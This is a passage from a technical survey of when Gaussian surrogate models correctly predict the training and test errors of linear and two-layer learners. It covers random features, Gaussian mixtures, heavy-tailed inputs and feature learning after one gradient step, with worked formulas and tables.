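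They also tested learning from a fixed data set. A convolutional generator trained on greyscale CIFAR100 images supplied the inputs, and a fixed Gaussian matrix and the sign function turned them into random features. Logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 then learned the teacher's labels from these features. The replica formula, with covariances estimated from samples, matched the test error of gradient descent for different numbers of samples and features. This is an easier test than fitting the pixels directly, because each feature already mixes all the pixels with random weights. The match also applies only to the proportional limit, and *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) reports that the equivalence can break down when the number of samples grows with the square of the dimension.

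### Generated images as Gaussian mixtures

Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data*, used random matrix theory to study images that BigGAN, a large generative adversarial network, generated for real classes. They analyzed the Gram matrix of the features that standard image-recognition networks compute from these images. This matrix contains the inner product of the feature vectors of every pair of images, and methods such as spectral clustering and support vector machines use the data only through it.

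The argument relies on concentration. A random vector is concentrated if every function of it with slope at most 1 stays close to its average, with a spread that does not grow with the dimension. For example, the length of a standard Gaussian vector varies by about 0.7 both in 3,072 dimensions, where the length is about 55, and in a million dimensions, where it is about 1,000. Applying a function of bounded slope to a concentrated vector gives another concentrated vector. Convolutions, rectified linear units and pooling all have bounded slope, so generated images and their features are concentrated by construction.

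The bound on the network's slope is the product of the bounds for its layers, and it must not grow with the network's width. BigGAN's training procedure helps by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Using a simplified model in which every training step is random, Seddik and colleagues derived a bound for networks of fixed depth that does not depend on width. With equal layer widths $d$, learning rate $1/d$ and a singular-value limit of 1, their bound for ten layers is about 32.

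They then proved that, as the numbers of images and features grow in proportion, the Gram matrix behaves to leading order as if each class were a Gaussian cloud with that class's mean and covariance. Their simulations agreed with this for both BigGAN images and real ImageNet photographs, although the theorem does not cover the photographs because no known function of bounded slope generates them.

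This surrogate has a separate mean and covariance for each class, so it contains more information about the data than a single Gaussian does. The theorem is also weaker than Gaussian equivalence, because it concerns the spectrum of the Gram matrix rather than the distribution of one preactivation. Concentrated vectors can have clearly non-Gaussian coordinates, such as uniformly distributed ones.

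### Learning curves from measured covariances

A random teacher produced the labels in the tests with deep generators, but Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, applied the Gaussian theory to real images with their real labels. In their model, the teacher and student act on different but correlated Gaussian vectors. The surrogate of the hidden manifold model is the special case where the teacher's vector is $c$ and the student's is $\hat x$. For any convex loss and penalty that satisfy mild conditions, they proved a formula for the training and test errors that depends on the covariances within and between the two vectors. They conjectured that the formula also holds for many kinds of real data and features, with measured covariances in place of the theoretical ones.

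For ridge regression, the formula does not require any knowledge of the teacher. The formulas for the effective penalty $s$ and the error $E$ from the previous section still apply. If the features have mean zero, the only new ingredient is

$$B(s)=\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\sum_{j=1}^N\chi_j^2\,\frac{\sigma_j+2s}{(\sigma_j+s)^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance and $\chi_j$ is the covariance between the label and the feature vector's component along eigenvector $j$. One can estimate all these quantities from a data set. If the labels are 1 and −1, then $\mathbb{E}[y^2]=1$.

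Loureiro and colleagues tested the prediction on odd and even MNIST digits, with a penalty of 0.01 and four kinds of features: raw pixels, random features with the error function, the kernel that these random features approach in the limit of many features, and the scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters. For all four, the predicted learning curves matched the measured ones, averaged over ten runs. In another experiment, a trained adversarial network generated the images, and a network trained on real data supplied the features for both teacher and student. The predictions matched these learning curves too, but Loureiro and colleagues also report cases where they do not match.

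The method is more useful for explaining learning curves than for forecasting them, because Loureiro and colleagues estimated the feature covariance from the full data set. Predicting the error for a small training set therefore required many more images than the set contained.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) derives a formula that starts from the raw inputs and assumes they are Gaussian. The formula also works on some real data sets. It becomes less accurate as the data sets get simpler, and for a tabular data set it reproduces only the rough trend. On synthetic Gaussian data, it needs a high effective dimension to be accurate with the Laplace kernel, but not with the smoother Gaussian kernel.

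The distribution of the inputs matters in kernel regression, even though it also uses the squared loss, because a kernel's features are nonlinear functions of the inputs. The covariances of these features therefore depend on higher moments of the inputs. For example, the feature $x_1^2$ has variance 2 if $x_1$ is a standard Gaussian variable and variance 0 if $x_1$ is 1 or −1. Loureiro and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the covariance after the nonlinear step.

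### Why ridge regression is a weaker test

Ridge regression can match the surrogate even when the preactivations are not Gaussian, as the example with two-peaked coordinates showed. The fitted weights depend on the training data only through the sample covariances of the features with each other and with the label, so training adds little dependence on anything beyond means and covariances. For labels that are linear in the inputs plus independent noise, Yaakoubi and colleagues derived that the limiting test error of ridge regression depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance. Their derivation assumes concentrated inputs and relies on a conjectured comparison theorem. It does not require Gaussian preactivations, so the agreement on MNIST is little evidence that the preactivations there are Gaussian.

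The agreement still rules out some kinds of data, such as the earlier example in which each input vector is multiplied by a random factor of 1 or 3. Such inputs are not concentrated, and they change the error even for the squared loss. For unpenalised least squares with $P=2N$ and a noisy linear label, a calculation gives a test error of 2.67 times the noise variance, whereas the Gaussian surrogate predicts 2 times.

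Classification errors depend on the whole distribution of the preactivation. Suppose the preactivation has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 on samples with label 1, and the mirrored distribution on samples with label −1. The mean squared error is then 0.40 whatever the distribution's shape. The student misclassifies 9% of the samples if the distribution is Gaussian, but none if the preactivation takes the values 0.2 and 1.4 with equal probability. If the mean drops to 0.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the error is 20% for the Gaussian and 50% for the two-valued distribution. With the logistic loss, the fitted weights also depend on more than covariances, because each sample's contribution to the gradient is scaled by a nonlinear function of its preactivation.

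Yaakoubi and colleagues found such a failure on MNIST. They trained a linear classifier on raw pixels to separate the digits 3 and 6 from the digits 4 and 7. The preactivations were clearly non-Gaussian, and the error predicted from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance differed clearly from the measured error. Training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the images also gave a substantially different error. Their corrected formula, which keeps the actual distribution of the images along the average fitted weights and adds independent Gaussian noise, closely matched the measured error.

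This result is consistent with the successful test of logistic regression on generated CIFAR100 images. In that test, a random direction in the latent space determined the label, and a random layer mixed the pixels before training. In the MNIST task, each class combines two digits that form separate groups of images, and the classifier acts directly on the pixels, so the distribution of its preactivation within a class can have more than one peak.

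## Failures caused by the data distribution and by larger sample sizes

The linear classifier on MNIST departed from its surrogate because of how the images are distributed. Gaussian equivalence can also fail on data drawn directly from the hidden manifold model, with a Gaussian latent vector and a random feature matrix, if the training set is large enough. The theorems for full-batch learning assume that $N$ and $P$ grow in proportion to $D$. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which is between 2.6 and 14 times $D^2$ if $D$ is taken from the diffusion-based estimates of its dimension (66 to 152).

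### Learning with $D^2$ samples

In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) let $N$ and $P$ both grow in proportion to $D^2$. The student is still a single linear unit acting on $x=f(Fc/\sqrt D)$. In the proportional limit, it cannot learn quadratic functions of the latent vector $c$, because there are about $D^2/2$ products $c_rc_s$ and far too few features and samples to distinguish them. With order $D^2$ of each, it can also learn these functions.

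A simplified student shows why this breaks the equivalence. It receives every quadratic function directly, as the features $(c_r^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $c_rc_s$ for $r<s$. There are $D(D+1)/2$ of them, or 1,275 at $D=50$. If a symmetric matrix $B$ holds the weights, the student's preactivation is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(c^\top Bc-\mathrm{tr}\,B\big)=\sum_{j=1}^D\beta_j\,\frac{g_j^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

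where $\beta_j$ are the eigenvalues of $B$ and $g_j$ are the components of $c$ along its eigenvectors, which are again independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the squares of the $\beta_j$ sum to 1, $\lambda$ has variance 1 and kurtosis $3+12\sum_j\beta_j^4$. It is close to Gaussian only if many eigenvalues share the weight.

Wen and colleagues compared two targets of this form, both with variance 1:

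- **A target spread over many directions.** All eigenvalues of its matrix shrink as $D$ grows. If they all equal $\pm1/\sqrt D$, the kurtosis is $3+12/D$, or 3.24 at $D=50$. For polynomials of one fixed degree in Gaussian variables, though not in general, a theorem of Nualart and Peccati guarantees a Gaussian limit whenever the kurtosis tends to 3.
- **A target that depends on one direction.** Here $y=(\nu^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $\nu$ is the component of $c$ along a fixed unit vector. The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and the kurtosis is 15 at every $D$. This is a shifted and scaled chi-squared variable, which never falls below −0.71.

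Ridge regression on noise-free labels gives a matrix that is a multiple $m$ of the target's matrix plus a remainder whose largest eigenvalue vanishes as $D$ grows. The remainder contributes independent Gaussian noise, so for both targets

$$\lambda\approx m\,y+t\,z,$$

with a standard Gaussian $z$. For the spread target, $y$ and $\lambda$ are jointly Gaussian. For the one-direction target, $\lambda$ contains the chi-squared term.

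The Gaussian surrogate replaces every quadratic feature with an independent Gaussian number, so it gives the same prediction for both targets. Its covariances and its mean squared error, $(1-m)^2+t^2$, are correct, but other measures of error are wrong. If $m=t$, the surrogate predicts that $\lambda$ has the wrong sign on 25% of test samples, while numerical integration gives 29% for the one-direction target.

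### Which losses reveal the failure

Wen and colleagues tested this with random features and rectified linear units, $D=50$, $P=1{,}250$ and a weak penalty. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\lambda)$, and measured the test error with either the squared loss or the 0-1 loss, which counts misclassified samples. The one-direction label was a constant plus a quadratic and a cubic Hermite polynomial of $\nu$. The spread label had quadratic and cubic parts of the same size with random coefficients.

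| Training loss | Test loss | Surrogate correct for the one-direction label? | Surrogate correct for the spread label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | squared | yes | yes |
| squared | 0-1 | no | yes |
| hinge | squared | no | yes |
| hinge | 0-1 | no | yes |

With squared-loss training and the 0-1 test loss, the surrogate has the right weights but the wrong distribution of preactivations on test samples. With hinge-loss training, the surrogate's weights are already wrong, because the fitted weights depend on more than means and covariances.

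### A Gaussian model conditioned on the signal

The non-Gaussian part comes only from the few directions that determine the label, so a small correction repairs the theory. Let $r_i=\mathbb{E}[u_i\nu]$ be the correlation between the unfolded coordinate $u_i$ and the signal $\nu$, which is of order $1/\sqrt D$. The conditional Gaussian model of Wen and colleagues keeps $\nu$ as it is and writes each input as

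$$\hat x_i=a+b\,r_i\,\nu+\hat f(2)\,r_i^2\,\frac{\nu^2-1}{\sqrt2}+G_i ,$$

where the $G_i$ are jointly Gaussian, independent of $\nu$, and account for all the remaining variance and correlation.

The third term is small enough for the proportional theory to ignore. It adds $(\nu^2-1)/\sqrt2$ times $\frac{\hat f(2)}{\sqrt N}\sum_iw_ir_i^2$ to the student's preactivation. Since $r_i^2$ is of order $1/D$, the second factor is at most of order $\sqrt N/D$. This bound vanishes as $D$ grows if $N$ is proportional to $D$, but stays of order one if $N$ is proportional to $D^2$. At $D=100$, $\sqrt N/D$ is 0.32 for 1,000 features and 1 for 10,000.

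If the label depends on $M$ latent directions, as with a teacher of $M$ hidden units, the model adds $M(M+1)/2$ non-Gaussian features, one for each square and each pairwise product of the input's projections onto those directions. For $M=2$ and orthogonal unit directions, these are $(\nu_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$, $(\nu_2^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\nu_1\nu_2$. The other features stay Gaussian, so the standard methods for Gaussian inputs still apply when the signal is held fixed. If the label has no component that depends on single directions, there is no signal to hold fixed, and the model reduces to the ordinary surrogate.

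Wen and colleagues proved that the conditional model gives the correct training error, and also the correct test error under additional assumptions about curvature. The proof replaces the samples one at a time, as Hu and Lu did, but first replaces only the parts of the features of degree three and higher, then replaces the rest in a second pass. The theorem requires a smooth convex loss, a polynomial folding function and a penalty that shrinks no faster than a power of $1/\log D$. The linear coefficient $b$ must also shrink like a power of $1/D$ with an exponent below one half, a technical condition used to control the largest eigenvalues. The simulations with rectified linear units fall outside these assumptions, so the evidence for agreement there is numerical.

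The correction affects other predictions besides the error rate. In a classification experiment with $D=50$ and $P=1{,}125$, Wen and colleagues measured how many features the student needs to separate its training set. The conditional model predicted this number accurately over a range of label noise levels, and the Gaussian surrogate did not. In another experiment, the label was the sign of $\nu^2-1$, so the true decision boundary consisted of two parallel hyperplanes. With $D=30$ and $P=2{,}250$, the conditional model described the student's quadratic decision boundary precisely.

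For $N$ and $P$ proportional to $D^k$ with $k>2$, the same approach has to keep polynomials of higher degree in the signal.

### The part of the data that the average weights pick out

With proportional sample sizes, the equivalence can still fail because of the distribution of the inputs. If $\bar w$ is the average of the fitted weights over training sets, the decomposition of Yaakoubi and colleagues gives, on a fresh sample,

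$$\lambda\approx\frac{\bar w\cdot x}{\sqrt N}+t\,z,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of the sample and its label. The second term comes from the fluctuation of the weights around $\bar w$. For a fixed input $x$ its variance depends on $x$ only through a quadratic form, and for concentrated inputs this form is nearly the same for every sample. Any non-Gaussian structure therefore comes from the projection $\bar w\cdot x$.

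This structure is more visible when $\bar w\cdot x$ accounts for more of the variance of $\lambda$. If $\bar w\cdot x$ takes two values with equal probability and accounts for a share $p$ of the variance, the kurtosis of $\lambda$ is $3-2p^2$, which is 2.5 for $p=0.5$ and 1.7 for $p=0.8$.

In the experiment with two-peaked coordinates, the loss was $(1-\eta)(y-\lambda)^2+\eta\,|y-\lambda|$, where $y$ is the label and $\lambda$ the preactivation, and the Gaussian surrogate failed when $\eta$ was positive. The fixed-point equations for full-batch learning suggest why. The squared loss shifts a training sample's preactivation towards its label in proportion to the gap between them, but the absolute error shifts it by at most $V$. Under the absolute error, the average shift therefore depends on how often the gap exceeds $V$, and so on the shape of the distribution.

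Yaakoubi and colleagues proved that the fitted weights concentrate for smooth convex losses and strongly convex penalties. The decomposition of the preactivation also requires minimiser universality. They are preparing a proof of this and know of no counterexample in the proportional regime. The equations that determine $\bar w$ and $t$, the numerical predictions based on them, and the ridge regression result all depend on the conjectured comparison theorem. The known version of that theorem, for Gaussian inputs, replaces an optimisation problem with a large random matrix by one with two random vectors.

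The decomposition also applies to inputs that are Gaussian once one fixes a low-dimensional variable $q$, such as the index of a cluster. If $x$ has mean $\mathbf m(q)$ and covariance $\Sigma(q)$ given $q$, then

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\bar w\cdot \mathbf m(q)}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\bar w\cdot\Sigma(q)\bar w}{N}+t^2}\;z .$$

A preactivation can thus be non-Gaussian because its centre varies with $q$, or because its width does. Mixtures of Gaussians show both effects.

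### When one Gaussian can stand in for a mixture

A mixture of Gaussian clouds is a natural model for data with several classes, but it is not Gaussian. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, studied linear classifiers trained on such mixtures, with labels set to 1 or −1 at random, independently of the inputs. If all clouds have the same covariance and the loss treats the two labels symmetrically, the minimum training loss is the same as for one centred Gaussian cloud with that covariance.

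The positions of the clouds do not matter because the labels are independent of them. Shifting a whole cloud's preactivations to one side helps the samples with one label and hurts about as many with the other.

The result concerns only the training loss, since random labels on test samples cannot be predicted better than chance. Without a penalty, and if the minimiser is unique, this loss does not depend on the covariance, because a change of variables turns any full-rank Gaussian into one with independent coordinates. For the squared loss, Gerace and colleagues found a training loss of $\frac12(1-N/P)$ for $P>N$, even when the Gaussian clouds have different covariances.

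Their experiments applied fixed feature maps to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR10. The training losses matched the Gaussian theory for the squared and hinge losses, with and without a penalty. The match for unpenalised least squares is not evidence about the images. Fitting $N$ weights removes $N$ of the $P$ dimensions of the label vector, so random labels leave an average loss of exactly $\frac12(1-N/P)$ for any inputs of full rank. The curves for the hinge loss and for penalised regression are better evidence that the theory applies to them.

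Clouds with different covariances break the equivalence. Gerace and colleagues built an example with 900 inputs in three blocks and two clouds centred at the origin. The variances in the three blocks were 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for one cloud and 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 for the other. For both the squared and the hinge loss, the training loss differed from that of a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance, though the gap was small and disappeared for strong penalties. This is the case of varying width in the formula above, since a preactivation is wide in one cloud and narrow in the other.

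### Labels that depend on the position of the clouds

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, replaced the random labels with those of a one-unit teacher that acts on the input $x$. A single Gaussian gives the correct training and test errors if the teacher's weights are uncorrelated with the centres of the clouds, the clouds share one covariance, and the loss and the labels are symmetric. Random teacher weights satisfy the first condition.

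For correlated teachers they solved ridge regression with two clouds exactly. The clouds have centres $\pm\mu/\sqrt N$ and identity covariance, and the labels are linear with noise variance $\Delta$. Let $\pi=\mu\cdot\tilde w/N$ measure the correlation, let $\gamma=|\mu|^2/N$, and let $|\tilde w|^2=N$. The error equals that of a single Gaussian with identity covariance multiplied by

$$1-\pi^2\,\frac{(1-\eta)^2(\gamma\eta^2+2\eta-1)}{\big(\Delta+(1-\eta)^2\big)(1+\gamma\eta)^2},\qquad \eta=\frac1{1+s},$$

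where $s$ is the effective penalty from the ridge formula. At $P/N=1.2$ and $\tau=0.7$, the setting of one of their experiments, $\eta$ is 0.5. If $\gamma=1$, the labels have no noise and the teacher points from one centre to the other ($\pi=1$), the error is 11% lower than the Gaussian value.

Whether this factor is a breakdown of Gaussian universality, as Pesce and colleagues present it, depends on which Gaussian is used for comparison. The spread between the two centres adds $\mu\mu^\top/N$ to the covariance of the inputs. Inserting the covariance $I+\mu\mu^\top/N$ into the ridge formula for a single Gaussian reproduces the factor exactly. For ridge regression, the failure therefore comes from leaving the term $\mu\mu^\top/N$ out of the covariance.

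With the logistic loss, matching the covariance may not be enough. Pesce and colleagues observed that the training error departs from their Gaussian prediction at small correlations for this loss too. The teacher's preactivation is then a mixture of Gaussians centred at $\pi$ and $-\pi$, which is not itself Gaussian.

Pesce and colleagues also used random teachers on real images. After a random feature layer, the test errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR10 agreed with the Gaussian theory. When they fitted greyscale CIFAR10 pixels directly, or applied a wavelet transform or orthogonal projections, the training error of unpenalised regression still matched the theory, but the test error was clearly different. The training errors again agree because of linear algebra, since the residual contains only label noise. Pesce and colleagues attribute the difference in test error to clusters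 with unequal covariances. Variation in contrast between images could have a similar effect, because it multiplies each image by its own factor.

### One Gaussian per class

When the label is the class, the natural surrogate has one Gaussian for each class, with that class's mean and covariance. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) shows that this surrogate is accurate for several learning methods, and that it also works for random features and for images from generative adversarial networks. The result assumes that a central limit theorem holds within each class.

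Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that one cannot check this assumption from the data distribution. They studied inputs for which one can:

$$x=\sum_{k=1}^N\big(y\,s_k+e_k\big)\,v_k ,$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the class, the $v_k$ are fixed vectors and the $e_k$ are independent noise variables with symmetric distributions and variance 1. Only a fixed number of factors have $s_k>0$ and so carry information about the class. For these inputs, the Gaussian mixture gives the correct training and test errors if the noise $e_k$ in every informative factor is Gaussian. The other factors can have any distribution with bounded fourth moments. The fitted weights spread over thousands of uninformative factors, whose noise averages out, but they align strongly with the few informative ones.

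In the special case of the squared loss, training on the original inputs and on the Gaussian mixture gives classifiers with the same error on any given test set. The error on the original data can still differ from the error on the mixture, because the preactivations have different distributions.

For Gaussian mixtures the squared loss is known to be the best choice, but Mai and Liao showed that this is not true in general for other mixtures. For example, suppose there are two informative factors with $s_1=s_2=1.5$, orthogonal vectors $v_k$ of equal length and unlimited data. Let $e_1$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability and let $e_2$ be Gaussian. The classifier trained with the squared loss depends only on means and covariances, which are the same for both factors, so it weights them equally. It misclassifies 1.1% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a Gaussian mixture with the same means and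 covariances. But the first factor never has the wrong sign, since it is 0.5 or 2.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other. A classifier trained with the logistic loss and a very small penalty puts nearly all its weight on that factor and makes almost no errors.

### Inputs with a random scale

In high dimension, all the inputs in the mixture model of Mai and Liao have nearly the same length. If each sample is instead scaled by its own random factor $\sigma$, so that $x=\sigma g$ with a Gaussian vector $g$, every preactivation is a mixture of Gaussians with variances $\sigma^2Q$, as in the earlier example with a factor of 1 or 3. If $\sigma^2$ has an inverse-gamma distribution, this mixture is a Student's $t$ distribution, which has heavy tails.

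Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, used the replica method to derive the errors of regression with such inputs and any convex loss. The equations for the order parameters keep their form, except that every average also runs over $\sigma$. These errors depend on the whole distribution of $\sigma$, so a Gaussian surrogate with the same covariance generally gives the wrong error.

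For inputs of finite variance, the surrogate becomes more accurate as the number of samples per input dimension, $P/N$, grows. Adomaityte and colleagues found that, for large $P/N$, the leading term of the squared error in the estimated weights is the noise variance divided by $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\,P/N$, as for Gaussian inputs of the same variance. For the example with a factor of 1 or 3, solving the equation for unpenalised least squares gives the following test errors, in units of the noise variance.

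| $P/N$ | Inputs with random factor 1 or 3 | Gaussian surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

If the variance is infinite, no Gaussian surrogate exists, and learning is faster. When the density of $\sigma$ falls like $\sigma^{-2a-1}$ with $a<1$ and the label noise has finite variance, the error in the weights decreases like $(N/P)^{1/a}$. For inputs with Cauchy tails, $a=1/2$ and the error decreases like $(N/P)^2$. A rough count explains the exponent. The $N$ largest of the $P$ factors satisfy $\sigma^2\gtrsim(P/N)^{1/a}$. The samples with these factors have large preactivations, but their label noise is no larger than usual, and there are just enough of them to determine $N$ weights.

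In the hidden manifold model, the effect of a random scale $\sigma$ on the latent vector depends on the folding function. The sign function removes the scale from the inputs, because $\mathrm{sign}(\sigma u)=\mathrm{sign}(u)$. The rectified linear unit multiplies the inputs by the same factor $\sigma$.

### Where the equivalence holds

The table lists the cases for a linear student. "Yes" means that a Gaussian surrogate with the same means and covariances gives the correct limiting error. The MNIST row comes from a finite-size experiment.

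| Data | Scaling | Loss | Target | Does the equivalence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden manifold, random features, smooth odd folding function | $N,P\propto D$ | smooth convex, with penalty | depends on a few latent directions | yes |
| Hidden manifold, random features | $N,P\propto D^2$ | squared in training and testing | depends on one latent direction | yes |
| Hidden manifold, random features | $N,P\propto D^2$ | non-quadratic in training or testing | depends on one latent direction | no; the conditional model is correct |
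| Hidden manifold, random features | $N,P\propto D^2$ | squared or hinge | quadratic and cubic, spread over many directions | yes |
| One latent dimension, sign function | $N\to\infty$, $D=1$ | any | any | no; the preactivation takes two values |
| Independent two-peaked coordinates | $P\propto N$ | squared | linear with noise | yes for the test error, though the preactivation is not Gaussian |
| Independent two-peaked coordinates | $P\propto N$ | squared plus absolute error | linear with noise | no |
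| Gaussian clouds, equal covariances | $P\propto N$ | convex and symmetric | random labels | yes for the training loss |
| Gaussian clouds, unequal covariances | $P\propto N$ | squared or hinge, with penalty | random labels | no, but the gap is small |
| Gaussian clouds, equal covariances | $P\propto N$ | convex and symmetric | teacher uncorrelated with the centres | yes |
| Two Gaussian clouds, identity covariance | $P\propto N$ | squared | linear teacher correlated with the centres | yes, if the covariance includes the spread between centres |
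| Linear factors, Gaussian noise in the informative ones | $P\propto N$ | smooth convex, with penalty | class | yes, with one Gaussian per class |
| Linear factors, non-Gaussian noise in an informative one | $P\propto N$ | smooth convex, with penalty | class | generally no, even with one Gaussian per class |
| Gaussian inputs times a random factor, finite variance | $P\propto N$ | squared | linear with noise | no, but the gap closes as $P/N$ grows |
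| MNIST pixels, digits 3 and 6 against 4 and 7 | finite | convex | class | no |

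## Failures caused by learned features

The failures described so far involve a fixed feature matrix $F$, which belongs either to a data generator or to a frozen layer of random features. Most networks also train their first layer, which can break Gaussian equivalence in two ways. The weights of many hidden units can grow along one common direction, making the units' outputs strongly correlated. A unit can also concentrate its weights on a few inputs, so that their non-Gaussian distribution carries over to its preactivation. The balance condition fails in both cases.

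### One gradient step on the first layer

The random features interpretation, in which $c$ is the raw input and $F$ holds the first-layer weights, also covers networks that train their first layer. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) let $N$, $D$ and $P$ grow in proportion. They took one step of gradient descent on $F$ with the squared loss, keeping the second-layer weights $v_i$ at their random initial values, of size about $1/\sqrt N$. They then froze the first layer and fitted the second by ridge regression on new samples. The labels came from a teacher with one unit.

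The step changes the preactivation of every hidden unit in nearly the same way:

$$u_i\;\to\;u_i+\eta\,b\,v_i\,(\hat w\cdot c),\qquad \hat w=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^P y_\mu c_\mu .$$

Each unit gains the same new term, $\hat w\cdot c$, multiplied by its own factor. Ba and colleagues proved that the exact gradient differs from this form by a relative error of order $1/\sqrt P$, up to logarithmic factors.

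The vector $\hat w$ is a noisy estimate of the teacher's direction. If the teacher's function has linear coefficient $b_*$ and mean square $h_*$, and the labels have no noise, the cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{|b_*|}{\sqrt{b_*^2+h_*D/P}} .$$

For the teacher function $\mathrm{erf}(\nu)$, this is 0.69 at $P=D$, 0.89 at $P=4D$ and 0.95 at $P=10D$. For an even function such as $\nu^2$, it is zero, and the network learns nothing about the teacher from the step.

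### Small steps preserve the equivalence

If $\eta$ stays of order one as $N$ grows, each preactivation changes by only about $1/\sqrt N$. The correlation between two hidden units changes by about $1/N$, far less than the $1/\sqrt D$ that random weights already produce. For odd activation functions, Ba and colleagues proved that ridge regression on the new features still has the same test error as on the Gaussian surrogate after any fixed number of such steps.

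The surrogate is linear in $c$ apart from noise, so the network cannot beat the best linear model on the raw input. For the teacher $\mathrm{erf}(\nu)$, which has a total variance of 0.465, the mean squared error is at least 0.040, the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part.

The step still improves on random features whenever $b$ and $b_*$ are nonzero, although the gain vanishes when the network is much wider than the input. If $\eta$ exceeds a threshold, one singular value of the weight matrix separates from the rest, and its singular vector aligns with the teacher. With $f=\mathrm{erf}$, the same teacher, $P=4D$ and $N=2D$, the formula of Ba and colleagues gives a threshold of about $\eta=2.5$. At $\eta=5$ the cosine between the singular vector and the teacher is 0.79. Gaussian equivalence can therefore hold even after measurable feature learning.

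Gaussian equivalence may not hold after long training. In simulations with $D=512$ and $\eta=0.2$, the surrogate's predictions matched the early part of a 50-step run. Ba and colleagues also observed that the equivalence can fail when the first layer is trained for longer.

### Large steps make one direction non-Gaussian

Let the step size $\eta$ grow like $N^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ now denotes this exponent. The input's component along the learned direction is $\kappa=\hat w\cdot c/|\hat w|$, which is a standard Gaussian variable on new samples. Unit $i$ then outputs $f(u_i+t_i\kappa)$, with $t_i$ of size $N^{\alpha-1/2}$.

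The term of degree $k$ in the Taylor expansion contributes a multiple of $\kappa^k$, of size $N^{k(\alpha-1/2)}$, to every unit. All $N$ units share this function, so a second layer with suitable weights can add up the contributions coherently, which multiplies their size by $\sqrt N$. The total is at least of order one when

$$\alpha\ge\frac{k-1}{2k}.$$

The term also requires a nonzero Hermite coefficient of degree $k$ in $f$. An odd activation function therefore produces no quadratic term.

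| Step size | Powers of $\kappa$ available to the second layer |
|---|---|
| between 1 and $N^{1/4}$ | $\kappa$ |
| between $N^{1/4}$ and $N^{1/3}$ | $\kappa,\ \kappa^2$ |
| between $N^{1/3}$ and $N^{3/8}$ | $\kappa,\ \kappa^2,\ \kappa^3$ |
| $N^{1/2}$ | no finite list is enough |

Moniri, Lee and colleagues proved this pattern in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023). Each available power adds one isolated singular value to the matrix of hidden-unit outputs. In a simulation with step size $P^{0.29}$, two such values appeared, and their singular vectors aligned with $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2$. Moniri and colleagues also showed that replacing the trained features with the untrained ones plus these few extra terms does not change the training or test error. Gaussian equivalence then applies only to the untrained part. With one extra term the network still learns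 only linear functions, but a second term lets it learn the quadratic part of the teacher as well.

At $\eta$ of order $\sqrt N$, the shifts $t_i$ are of order one. In a latent basis that contains the learned direction, one column of $F$ has entries of order $\sqrt D$, which violates the balance condition even for random second-layer weights. Holding $\kappa$ fixed avoids this problem, much as in the conditional Gaussian model for quadratic sample sizes. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) proves that the resulting conditional Gaussian features give the correct training and test errors, under conditions that include a nonzero linear part of the target.

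Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, gave an explicit formula for the case where all initial second-layer weights are equal. Every unit then receives the same shift $r\kappa$. If the $u_i$ keep variance 1, the three coefficients of the ordinary surrogate become functions of $\kappa$:

$$\hat x_i=a(\kappa)+b(\kappa)\,u_i+\sqrt{h(\kappa)-a(\kappa)^2-b(\kappa)^2}\;z_i ,$$

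where $a(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}[f(u+r\kappa)]$, $b(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}[uf(u+r\kappa)]$ and $h(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}[f(u+r\kappa)^2]$ are averages over a standard Gaussian $u$. For $f=\mathrm{erf}$, the first two are $\mathrm{erf}(r\kappa/\sqrt3)$ and $0.651\,e^{-r^2\kappa^2/3}$. With $r=1$, the features of a sample at $\kappa=0$ centre on zero and respond to $u_i$ with slope 0.65. At $\kappa=2$ they centre on 0.90 with slope 0.17, because the units are close to saturation. No single Gaussian distribution has both properties.

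The second layer can now fit any combination of $a(\kappa)$ and $\kappa\,b(\kappa)$, but only linear functions of the other directions. If the teacher is $\mathrm{erf}(\nu)$ and the first step used so many samples that $\kappa=\nu$, the choice $r=\sqrt3$ makes $a(\kappa)$ equal to the teacher's function. Ba and colleagues proved that, for this activation and teacher, the error after one large step is at most of order $D/P$, so the error falls below the linear limit of 0.040 when $P/D$ is large. Their general bound contains ten times the error of a specially constructed student, so it proves an advantage only for some pairs of activation and teacher.

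Cui and colleagues compared their formula with trained networks at $D=N=2{,}000$, using $\tanh$ units and $\tanh$ or sine teachers. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. For the sine teacher, networks with untrained features had errors well above that of the best linear predictor, while networks with a trained first layer had errors below it. The derivation uses the replica method and treats the remaining changes in the first layer as random, so the simulations are an important part of the evidence. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the analysis to inputs drawn from Gaussian mixtures.

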